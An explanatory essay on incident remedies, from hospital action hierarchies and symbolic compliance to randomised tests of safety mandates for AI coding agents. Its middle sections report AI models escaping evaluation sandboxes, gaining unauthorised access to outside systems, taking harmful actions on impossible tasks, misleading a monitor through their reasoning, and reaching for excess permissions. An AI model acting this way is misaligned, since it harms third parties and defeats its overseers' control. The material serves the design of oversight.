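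In 2001 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, adapted the ranking for teams that investigate medical incidents. The resulting "action hierarchy" appears in a 2015 guide to such investigations from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*. The last column below applies the tiers to AI agents and is not part of the guide.

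| Tier | Examples from hospitals | Possible equivalents for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing that fits only the correct connector; removing unnecessary steps | A role that cannot delete live data |
| Intermediate | Two nurses calculating a dose independently; simulation training with refresher sessions; checklists | Two engineers separately working out what a command will delete; regular practice on a disposable copy |
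| Weaker | One person reviewing another's calculation; ordinary training; warnings; new policies | A colleague approving a change after reading the author's explanation; an online course |

Training and double checks each appear in two tiers, so an order to "train staff and add peer review" could be weak or intermediate depending on how a company carries it out. Amazon has not published enough about its own measures to tell which applies. The split fits the evidence: nurses' second checks seemed to help more when they were independent, and training has more support when it includes practice.

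IHI accepts that hospitals will use the weaker remedies, since staff need training to become proficient and a new policy can serve as a stopgap while engineers build something better. But it says each investigation should produce at least one action from the upper two tiers. The top tier includes "tangible involvement by leadership", such as managers joining safety evaluations on the wards, which relies on people as much as training does.

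### What hospital investigators recommend

Investigators seldom recommend the strongest remedies. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined 300 investigations of the most serious incidents at 56 Australian health services. Using the VA's criteria, they classed 43% of the recommendations as weak, 51% as medium and about 6% as strong. Only roughly 80 of the 1,300 recommendations were strong, so at least about 70% of the investigations produced none.

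Strong remedies are rare in other studies too. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (2023), a review of earlier research, put them at under 7%. The share of weak remedies varies more. In *Experience feedback committees* (2018), a study of hospital departments, 22% of 206 corrective actions were staff training, 30% were new or revised procedures, 34% were changes to how the department organised its work, and only 8% were improvements to a device.

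*Our first review* (2020), a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, found that most recommendations made after incidents were weak. When investigators traced an incident to someone's behaviour, they usually proposed discussing it at a meeting, re-educating the person or holding a one-off training session. In one case, a patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic, partly because of unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The investigators recommended telling other staff about the incident but did not explain what had been unclear.

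These studies count kinds of remedy and do not measure what happened afterwards. The label "weak" is a prediction based on the hierarchy, so a high share of weak recommendations shows that investigators depart from the ranking. That would harm patients only if the ranking is right. Bowditch and colleagues also note that there is little evidence that incident investigations in health care reduce harm.

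### Whether the evidence supports the ranking

Much of the case for the hierarchy rests on reasoning. People forget, get interrupted and change jobs, while a connector that doesn't fit prevents the wrong connection no matter who is working. This argument is persuasive for a single hazard with an obvious barrier, but it doesn't show that system changes as a group prevent more failures than training does.

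IHI supports its advice partly with a study of VA hospitals. *Effective interventions and implementation strategies to reduce adverse drug events* (Mills, Neily and colleagues, 2008) collected 993 actions that the hospitals had planned after medication errors, and asked each hospital's safety manager how well they had worked. The main analysis covered 560 actions that the hospitals had fully carried out and evaluated. Managers were less likely to rate the outcome "much better" after training, and gave better ratings after improvements to equipment or computers.

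The correlations were weak, at −0.12 for training and 0.10 for equipment, so each accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ratings. The managers were also rating their own hospitals' work. They presumably knew the VA's hierarchy, which was already four years old, and may have expected new equipment to do better than a course. Hospitals may also have chosen training for the problems they had no better idea how to solve. The ratings do not show that training made anything worse, though the summary's claim that training without other action "was associated with worse outcomes" is easily read that way.

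The analysis also left out remedies that hospitals never finished. Mills and colleagues found that equipment and computer changes were the hardest to put in place, though this correlation was even smaller. A company choosing a remedy has to consider the risk that it will never be finished. If a new permission system would prevent 80% of failures but has only a 40% chance of going live, it would prevent 32% of failures on average, less than a measure that is certain to go live and prevents 35%.

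*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a broader review that combined 100 studies of 120 measures, offers better support. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when they worked without anyone at the workplace deciding to use them. Safety training was ineffective without other measures, which fits the trials in which training improved habits but not health.

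Even this evidence is mostly indirect. Only 16 of the 100 studies were randomised trials, and about a third were of high quality. The review mainly compares barriers tried against some hazards with training courses tried against others. Engineers can build a barrier only when they understand the hazard well, and Dyreborg and colleagues found that measures worked better when they were based on firm knowledge of what causes the injuries. Engineering may therefore appear more effective partly because it is used on hazards that are well understood. Dyreborg and colleagues also describe the evidence on safety training as insufficient or limited, and their search for studies ended in July 2015.

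A ranking built for factories also may not transfer to other work. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, applied the industrial hierarchy to remedies that clinical teams had proposed in four English hospitals, and questioned how well it suits health care. The hierarchy fits software better in some ways, because a company can change a permission for every engineer in one day. It fits worse in another way because, unlike a lathe, an AI agent trying to finish a task may look for a way around the controls on it.

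People work around barriers too. If an agent's permissions are too narrow for its job, a busy engineer may lend it a more powerful login, which gives it wider access than before and leaves the company with no record of the change. A barrier can also create a hazard, as when a rule against deleting anything stops an engineer from removing a faulty component that is spreading damage.

The most basic problem is that somebody has to set the barrier up correctly. Suppose engineers forget a manual check 5% of the time, and the company replaces it with an automatic block that it misconfigures on 5% of its systems. If the systems are equally busy, the average protection is the same. But the misconfigured systems are unprotected every time, so a test can find them, while the forgotten checks are scattered and hard to predict. In a hospital example from IHI, staff install metal detectors outside MRI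 rooms, then carry five metal objects past each detector, and the alarm has to sound every time. A company could similarly have an agent try to delete a dummy database and confirm that the system blocks it, which is a quicker test than any that exists for a training course.

### What each change would do for an AI agent

Alexey Grigorev lost a database while using Claude Code, after a setup mistake on a new laptop. His case shows what different system changes can prevent. A company could respond to such a loss by ordering engineers to read every command, or by changing what the agent can do.

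With narrower permissions, the agent could have updated the website but not deleted the database, and the laptop's faulty settings would not have mattered. Narrower permissions would also address the overly broad role behind the Cost Explorer disruption. But an agent can still do harm with the permissions it keeps, for example by overwriting every customer's address in a table it is supposed to edit. Some jobs also require an agent to delete data. Suppose 200 engineers can let an agent delete live data and only ten need to. Withdrawing the right from the other 190 removes it from 95% of the engineers, but reduces the risk by only 40% if the remaining ten account for 60% of the deletions and each deletion is equally risky.

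Separating test systems from production addresses Grigorev's mistake more directly, because an agent working in the test environment cannot damage production by confusing the two. But if the same login works in both and only a label or setting distinguishes them, a mistake on a laptop can still send a command to the wrong one. Even complete separation does not help with a faulty change that passes its tests and goes into production as planned.

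With delayed deletion, the system hides deleted data but keeps it for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, before erasing it. This makes most accidental deletions reversible. It does not prevent an outage, since a website stops working as soon as its data disappears. The delay is useless if the agent has permission to skip it or if nobody notices the loss in time. It may not cover overwritten data, and a company that must erase a customer's records promptly needs an exception, which an agent could misuse.

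A backup protects against more kinds of loss, as long as the agent's login can't change or delete the copy. With an independent copy, Grigorev might not have needed AWS support to recover the course data, though the site would still have been down during the restoration. A company that restores from daily backups loses 12 hours of new data on average, and up to 24. If an agent has been corrupting records for a month and the company keeps copies for only two weeks, every copy contains the damage. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may also not work.

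The last option is to change the agent's instructions, for example by telling it never to delete anything in production without asking. This removes failures that happen because the agent wasn't told what is off limits. It takes little work, and unlike a course for engineers, it applies to every session at once and its effect doesn't fade over the following months. But it is more like a new policy than a barrier, because it works only if the agent complies.

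### Anthropic's measures after its evaluation incidents

Anthropic's experience in 2026 provides some evidence on instructions and barriers together. Before releasing a model, the company switches off the usual safeguards and tests how well the model can break into computer systems. The tests are supposed to run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that models in such tests had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that supplied the environments had left a connection open.

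Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of the problem. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out a package of measures:

| Measure | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|
| Pausing evaluations, and pausing riskier training environments for several weeks | Reduced exposure |
| No internet access by default, with a check of the sandbox before every evaluation | System change |
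| An automatic monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person | System change |
| Prompts that state the permitted targets, actions and network limits | Changed instructions |
| Manual review of some high-risk training environments before they restart | Added review |

Like suspending a driver's licence, pausing an evaluation prevents incidents by stopping the activity that could cause them. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some training environments to give itself time to add monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). By the end of August, the evaluations and most of the training had resumed.

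Closing the internet connection addresses the incidents most directly, and unlike training and review, it works even if the investigators misjudge the cause. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January, and concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. Under either diagnosis, a sealed sandbox would have kept the models away from other people's computers.

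A sealed sandbox still leaves some risks. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped one through a previously unknown software flaw. Some tests also need internet access, which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately provided in a separate test where Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents at several organisations had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the tests.

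The evidence on clearer instructions is mixed. In July, Anthropic thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompts had explained what was out of bounds. For the September assessment, Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with altered information. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised its actions. Mythos 5 mostly continued when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

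Anthropic also ran simulations in which the task was impossible within the stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the automated tester was set up to provoke bad behaviour and the models' output identified the situation as fake. Even so, stating the limits was clearly not enough to prevent these actions. Anthropic now also asks its partners to confirm that each task can be solved, since agents given an impossible task often look for a solution outside the stated limits.

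Anthropic reports that during earlier work on its training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for too long. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Anthropic ran its monitors on records of the original incidents to see whether they would have helped. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after these incidents and with this kind of failure in mind, so they may do less well on the next incident. The automated check in Claude Code, which Anthropic designed for ordinary users, would have blocked 66% of the model's actions in one incident, 55% in another and 7% in the third.

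A different monitor, which reads records afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Anthropic's October analysis of the British incident did not settle whether the models themselves have improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they more often realised they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, tests will overstate any improvement in real use.

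Outside scrutiny has been limited so far. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees.

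Anthropic does not appear to have published any figures showing that such incidents have become rarer since the changes, and detecting a decline by counting incidents would take a long time. The first search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. If incidents occurred independently at that rate, another 141,006 runs would still have about a 5% chance of producing none (e⁻³), so Anthropic would need roughly that many runs without an incident before luck became an unlikely explanation. The number needed is probably higher, because the incidents all came from environments built by one partner and so were not independent. An engineer can instead check whether a sandbox is sealed before the first run.

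## Why organisations order training and review

Organisations often order training and review, even though narrower permissions may often protect better than asking people to take care. One explanation is that these mandates mainly signal diligence to customers, regulators and senior managers. This would be symbolic compliance, which means adopting a measure that shows diligence to outsiders without changing how the work is done.

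The explanation makes separate claims about motives and results, and either can be true without the other. A course ordered for show can still prevent failures. UC San Diego Health took its phishing training seriously enough to test it in a randomised trial, but the training had little effect.

### Three accounts of measures adopted for show

The classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), starts from a society's shared beliefs about what a properly run organisation has, such as a safety department or a training programme. Organisations that adopt these things gain legitimacy, which brings resources and improves their chance of survival, whether or not the things help with the work. But following every rule closely would often get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the official structure and "decouple" daily practice from it. They also relax their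 internal controls, since close checking would expose the gap.

On this account, ordering a useless course can be sensible. According to *Institutionalized Rules and Formal Structures*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, the article proposed research into whether organisations that adopt more of these rules are more successful and more likely to survive.

The nurses in Sydney signed for nearly every double check but almost never did it independently. This looks like decoupling, but it doesn't show that the hospital wanted the rule for appearances. The same pattern would appear if the hospital meant the rule sincerely but the nurses were too busy to follow it.

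In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman explains how symbolic measures can become the legal standard. The United States banned discrimination at work in 1964, but the law did not make clear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by adopting policies, training and complaint procedures, on the advice of lawyers and personnel specialists. As these measures spread, they began to look like compliance. Judges then began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they reduced discrimination, so employers helped to define the law that was supposed to control them. In his review, *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin counts insurance underwriters among the experts who helped to develop and justify such measures.

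Another review, *Let's Talk* (2019), identifies three factors in Edelman's account that contribute to symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries. All three seem to be present for AI agents. The law does not spell out how to supervise a coding agent, companies rarely publish counts of agent-related failures, and many advisers offer help with compliance. However, a company has a much stronger reason to want an effective remedy for outages than for discrimination, because outages cost it sales while discrimination mostly hurts other people.

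Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, make a similar argument about safety departments. "Safety work" is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, and the "safety of work" is the actual prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, which may contribute to preventing injuries but also serves other purposes. The critical blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* lists their four kinds of safety work:

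- social, which affirms that the organisation values safety
- demonstrated, which proves safety to outsiders
- administrative, which sets rules and follows them
- physical, which changes the working environment

A course ordered after an outage can serve the first three purposes without touching the fourth. (The blog post rejects the whole list, on the grounds that safety means helping people to tackle risk.)

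*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) studied safety staff at work. The staff concentrated on the first three kinds of safety work, found physical changes hard to bring about inside the organisation, and often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. Line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. This suggests a less cynical explanation for weak remedies, which is that whoever has to respond to an incident may have the authority to order a training course but not to rebuild the permission system.

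### Why training is the easy choice

A company can announce a training course within days of an outage, while redesigning permissions may take months and can break other systems. Training also produces a list of names and completion dates, which is easier to show an auditor than evidence that engineers have become more careful.

Training and review also seem cheap, although much of their cost is hidden in other teams' budgets. Suppose a company makes 2,000 engineers take a one-hour course every year. Over five years, that uses 10,000 hours of their time. Ten engineers working full-time for six months to narrow the company's permissions would use about the same (10 × 26 weeks × 40 hours = 10,400). The permissions project needs an approved budget, but the course's hours are spread across many engineers and nobody adds them up. The time spent on added review is spread out and uncounted in the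 same way.

Ordering training also implies that a person caused the incident. If an engineer made a mistake, the company can correct the engineer and leave its tools and deadlines alone. A company that sells the agent has a further reason to prefer this explanation, since "user error" harms the product's reputation less than a faulty agent would. This doesn't prove bad faith, because someone who believes the engineer was at fault would also order training.

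### What regulators and insurers ask for

Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) explains that American hospitals must report data breaches to federal authorities, who may then investigate and oversee the hospital's corrective action. Settlements in such cases commonly require staff training. The payment-card industry's security standard also requires it, and insurers may ask about it before they offer cover against cyberattacks. Once a contract or settlement requires a course, a manager has a reason to run it whether or not it works.

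Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act applied from February 2025 and originally required every provider (roughly, a company that develops an AI system) and every deployer (an organisation that uses one) to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The European Commission proposed dropping this duty for companies, but the European Parliament insisted on a milder version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

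The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of what their staff already know and how they will use the system. They do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, because, according to the preamble, strict obligations would not suit every company and would burden smaller ones in particular.

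Article 4 covers AI systems of every kind, so it applies to a European company whose engineers use coding agents. In Rae and Provan's terms, it requires safety work but sets no standard for the safety of work. *AI literacy*, the guidance from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, strengthens the incentive to document. It warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, and recommends good records so that an organisation can prove its compliance "at any time". A company that has just had an agent-related failure would have reason to want such a record before the next one. The guidance also recommends regularly evaluating whether the measures met their objectives, so a company that followed all of it would do more than document its training.

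Enforcement of the literacy duty is recent. In guidance issued before the amendment, the Commission expected supervision to begin on 3 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The other duty applies to "high-risk" systems. Article 26(2), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This demands more than a second signature, because the reviewer needs real authority and, arguably, enough time. The 2026 amendments kept the wording, as the updated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows, but postponed the duty, which was due to apply from August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI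 built into regulated products.

An agent that edits code or cloud settings would not usually fall into those categories, so Article 26 would rarely require the kind of review that Amazon introduced. Where it does apply, companies may still comply only on paper. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume that is enough.

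Legal pressure better explains general training courses than the measures companies order after a particular outage. No public account suggests that a regulator required any of Amazon's reported measures.

### Telling a signal from a safety measure

The signalling claim is useful only if it predicts behaviour that we wouldn't expect from a company sincerely trying to prevent failures. It makes at least three predictions about how a company will treat its mandate, but each predicted behaviour also has an innocent explanation.

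| If the mandate is mainly a signal | Why a sincere company might do the same | What would count against signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Managers track who has completed it, but not later failures | Severe failures are too rare to reveal a trend | They also track near misses, and change the measure when the figures are poor |
| Its content does not match the cause of the incident | Investigators misjudged the cause, or wanted to cover other risks too | The course rehearses the decision that went wrong |
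| The company never withdraws it | It may be working | The company sets an end date, or drops the measure after it fails a test |

Confirming a prediction of the signalling explanation is only weak evidence for it, because the innocent explanations are common. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all mandates are mainly signals, and that companies track only completion for 90% of those and 60% of the sincere ones. Learning that a company tracks only completion raises the probability that its mandate is a signal from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Learning instead that it tracks failures as well lowers the probability to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. Evidence against signalling is more informative in this example, and a company that wants people to believe its mandate is sincere could easily provide it by showing that it tracks failures.

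If a measure is meant as a signal to outsiders, we would expect the organisation to publicise it. Amazon announced its peer review rule in a public rebuttal, which fits this explanation. The reported 90-day reset fits it poorly, because it became known through internal documents and had an end date, though it could still have been a signal to senior managers.

The hospitals that stopped requiring double checks are also evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that organisations never withdraw such rules. Any organisation that randomly withholds its own training to test whether it works is evidence against it too, because a company interested only in appearances would gain nothing from the result.

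Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, tried to separate symbolic from genuine adoption of IT security across more than 5,000 American hospitals, which had 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. Because nobody can directly observe how sincerely a hospital adopts a practice, they used a statistical model that sorts hospitals into hidden groups by how their breach risk changed over time. Characteristics such as size and ownership helped predict each hospital's group. Two groups fitted the data, and security spending reduced breaches in only one of them, after some time. They called the hospitals in that group "substantive" adopters and the others "symbolic". The symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit, non-teaching hospitals.

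The result matches the theory's prediction, but the labels are an interpretation. The model formed the groups partly from their breach records, so one group's better results are unsurprising. Smaller hospitals, however sincere, may also get less from the same software because they have fewer specialists to run it. A more convincing test would first measure daily practice, as the observers in Sydney did, and then check whether it predicts later failures.

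### When a signal changes behaviour

Even a measure adopted for show may work. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), another review of Edelman's book, asks when symbolic structures might be effective. Angst and colleagues mention a study in which burglars said that a sticker advertising an alarm put them off, whether or not the house had one. The sticker works because burglars who read it can go elsewhere. A mandate can work in a similar way only if it influences someone whose behaviour affects the risk. Amazon's peer review requirement may reassure customers, but their confidence does not limit what an engineer's role permits.

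Engineers are a more promising audience. An order from the top shows them that the company will accept slower work in return for fewer outages, which they may have doubted. It can also make carelessness riskier for them, because an engineer who knows that someone will ask who approved a change has more reason to read it. The phishing trial in which a stern email worked as well as a lesson supports this idea, though only over a few weeks. The order presumably has less effect if engineers can see that nobody checks. A company that orders careful review but pays engineers more for making more changes also gives them a financial reason to disregard the order.

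*Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 US-listed companies over eight years and found that security spending prevented breaches only when combined with greater awareness of threats and countermeasures. This is some evidence that awareness matters, but companies with more aware staff probably differ in other ways, and finishing a course does not guarantee awareness.

The best evidence that outside pressure can produce real safety comes from workplace inspections. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied 409 Californian workplaces in dangerous industries that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. They compared each one with a similar workplace that was eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and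 the cost of injuries by 26%. The margins of error run from about 2% to 16% and from about 8% to 40%. (The published ranges look wider because they appear to be on a logarithmic scale.)

Companies usually recover after a bad year, and random selection keeps that recovery from being credited to the inspection. The researchers also counted insurance claims instead of using the companies' own injury logs, because inspectors often order companies to keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise even when an inspection succeeds. Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement seemed to last at least five years and that the study found no sign of harm to jobs, sales or company survival.

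The design was close to a randomised trial. The US Department of Labor noted that the researchers had to construct the comparison group by matching because they did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip workplaces, and a few of those may have ended up in the comparison group. The department rated the evidence "moderate". The two groups had similar injury records and trends beforehand, which makes a large bias less likely.

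These results are evidence that external pressure can produce more than paperwork, but they do not show that a signal is enough. An inspector visits the workplace, looks for hazards and can require the employer to remove them. Levine suggests that the benefit could come from fixing a violation, from the inspector's advice or from greater awareness afterwards, and only the last resembles a signal. The closest equivalent for AI agents would be an outsider who arrives unannounced and checks what the agents' roles allow them to delete. A regulator who asked only for training records would be doing something quite different. The Australian regulator Comcare held a session with Rae and Provan, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, which raised the question of what evidence supports such indirect pressure.

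### Whether compulsion weakens a remedy

Kwon and Johnson (2014) compared security investments that healthcare organisations made before any breach with those they made in response to one. Their sample covered 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. Proactive investments were associated with fewer security failures than reactive ones and were more cost-effective, according to Johnson's summary, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* Proactive investments did more good when organisations made them voluntarily than when external pressure forced them to.

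The first finding may not be evidence against post-incident mandates, even though they are reactive by definition. An organisation that has had a breach may have weaker defences or hold data that attracts more criminals, and either would make another breach more likely whatever it bought in response.

The second finding fits the evidence that carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from forced ones. Compulsion can still do good, because a rule also reaches organisations that would otherwise have done nothing. Suppose 20 of 100 similar hospitals would buy a security system voluntarily, and it would prevent 30% of their breaches. Without a rule, breaches across all 100 fall by 6%. If a law makes every hospital buy the system and reluctant use cuts its benefit to 10%, breaches fall by 10%. The law prevents more breaches in total, although each system is much less effective. Similarly,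 the benefit of a company ordering its own engineers to review changes depends partly on how many were already doing so carefully.

### The cost to heart patients

A mandate adopted mainly for show may do harm without bringing any benefit. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) examined outcomes for heart patients after hospitals had data breaches. Hospitals often respond to a breach with longer passwords, extra login steps and computers that log staff out sooner. These measures can delay a doctor who needs a patient's record at once.

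The study covered 3,025 American hospitals from 2012 to 2016 and compared changes at the 311 that had a breach with changes at the rest. Over the three years after a breach, the time from a patient's arrival to an electrocardiogram, a test of the heart's electrical activity, rose by up to 2.7 minutes. Guidelines allow ten minutes at most. The share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days rose by up to 0.36 percentage points, or 36 more deaths per 10,000 heart attacks. According to the researchers, quoted by Alder in the HIPAA Journal, this increase cancelled about a year's progress in treatment.

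The researchers blame the security measures because the harm built up over years, as new measures would. A breach alone should have caused a quicker and briefer disruption. But they had no data on which measures each hospital introduced. A hospital with money troubles or a difficult change of computer system might have both a breach and slower care, even if it added no security measures.

Chen, Chou and Peng (2025), in *Impacts of Hospital Data Breach on Healthcare Quality*, found the opposite in Florida. After a breach, patients moved from the emergency department to a hospital bed about 34 minutes sooner, and the in-hospital death rate among heart-attack patients fell by one percentage point. Breached hospitals also improved their computer systems, which could explain the faster care. The analysis used about 1.3 million patient records from only 12 hospitals, so a few unusual hospitals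 could have produced the result. The national study is broader, but neither study measured the remedies directly.

The two findings may both be right, because replacing an old records system could speed up care while adding login steps could slow it down. If so, the kind of remedy matters more than whether the hospital had to act. For AI agents, the obvious danger is an approval rule that still applies during an outage, when an engineer may need an agent to restore a service at once and the only authorised reviewer is asleep. Johnson suggested to Vanderbilt University that hospitals include a way to "break glass in case of emergency". A company could likewise let an engineer bypass approval in an emergency, provided the system records every bypass and somebody reviews it the next day.

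## How to test a mandate for agent tools

Suppose a software company has 400 teams that use coding agents, and an agent has just deleted live customer data. Managers are considering a practical course, a second engineer's approval for dangerous actions, and narrower permissions. Giving each measure to some of the teams, chosen at random, would let the managers compare the results. They will probably never learn which measure helped if they order all three for everyone.

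Companies already run experiments like this when they decide whether to adopt coding tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three of them. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer each gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, before the others. These experiments measured output, not safety, but the same method would suit a mandate and would run into some of the same problems.

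### Stating the question

The company could test whether teams assigned to a measure have fewer serious agent-related failures per 100,000 agent actions over 12 months than teams assigned to carry on as before.

Each measure has to be specific enough for another company to repeat. The training is a one-hour exercise every two months in which engineers predict what an agent's commands would delete. Under the review rule, a second engineer who works on the same system must approve any agent action that would delete or overwrite live data. The system change removes agents' permission to take those actions, except through a role that expires after an hour. Teams that get none of these measures keep their existing safeguards.

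The test should include every team that uses agents, whether or not it has had a failure. If only the teams that had failed were trained, regression to the mean would again distort the results, and so would the lasting differences between people that Hydari and colleagues had to correct for.

Analysts should keep every team in its assigned group, even if the team skips the course or finds a way around the approvals, because the company wants to know the effect of ordering the measure. That effect is small if people ignore the order. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails five months later raised the share to 42.5%. An evaluation that ended before the reminders would mostly have measured the effect of an email that few people acted on.

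An approval rule may lead engineers to avoid using the agent for risky jobs, so the company should also count failures per completed change, whether or not an agent made the change.

### How many serious failures a test needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of finding an effect where there is none. For two equally large groups, the formula for rare events in Cundill and Alexander (2015), in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, can be rearranged to give the number of failures the control group must have:

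failures in the control group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/r) ÷ (ln r)²

Here r is the failure rate with the measure divided by the rate without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and the 0.84 to the 80%. If the measure halves failures, r is 0.5 and the control group needs 7.85 × 3 ÷ 0.48 = 49 failures. The treated group would have about 24 in the same period.

| True effect of the measure | Failures in control group | Failures in treated group | Time needed if the control group has one a month |
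|---|---|---|---|
| Halves failures | 49 | 24 | 4 years |
| Prevents a quarter | 221 | 166 | 18 years |
| Prevents a fifth | 355 | 284 | 30 years |

To detect a fall of a fifth, the company would thus need about 640 serious failures in all.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if every team had the same underlying risk. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives a formula that allows for differences in risk between teams. If the teams' underlying failure rates vary so much that their standard deviation equals their average, a test with 200 teams in each of two groups would take nearly five years to detect a halving. A test of three measures needs four groups of 100 teams and would take about 13 years, during which the company would replace its agents many times.

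A company can't make up for having few serious failures to measure by slightly lowering its standard of evidence. Effects are hard to estimate precisely even for completed tasks, which are far more common. When Cui and colleagues combined data on 4,867 developers, they estimated that using Copilot raised completed tasks by 26%, with a confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

### Outcomes that happen more often

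The company needs to count something more frequent that is still closely connected to serious failures. It has several candidates.

| Outcome | Advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked destructive actions | The system records them automatically | Stricter blocking raises the count even if agents are no more dangerous |
| Rollbacks of faulty changes | Already in the company's records | They miss deletions and faults that nobody has noticed |
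| Near misses | They resemble real failures | People may report fewer if they fear blame |
| Seeded faults | The company knows how many there were | They may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |

Near misses can be very informative. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour, which includes one agent that uploaded an engineer's login token to a shared computing cluster and another that tried to restructure a live database. In a third case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that its automated check stopped this attempt. If a control group had 20 such events a month, it would take about 18 months to detect a 20% fall and less than three months to detect a 50% fall.

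Blocked actions are even more common. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses Anthropic's automated check, about 10% of sessions include at least one. But some blocked actions are harmless, and the count depends on the mandate being tested, since one that narrows permissions would lead to more blocked actions.

The company can put the same automatic block behind each group's own safeguards. In the review group, for example, an action would reach the block only after a second engineer had approved it. In the permissions group, it would reach the block only if the role's limits allowed it. The company then counts the destructive actions that the block stops in each group. These are failures that the group's own measure did not prevent, but they do no harm. The count leaves out anything the block fails to recognise, so the company still has to record failures that get past it. If the block stops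 nearly everything, the company may not need the other measures.

Reviewers' own ratings of how thoroughly they checked are weaker evidence. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues were often confident in faulty code. They also rated how thoroughly they had checked it on a five-point scale. The sixteen people who caught one hidden fault and missed another rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others, so a rating is useful only when compared with the same person's usual rating. Employees could also easily exaggerate their ratings once managers took an interest. Heart rate did not distinguish caught faults from missed ones, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

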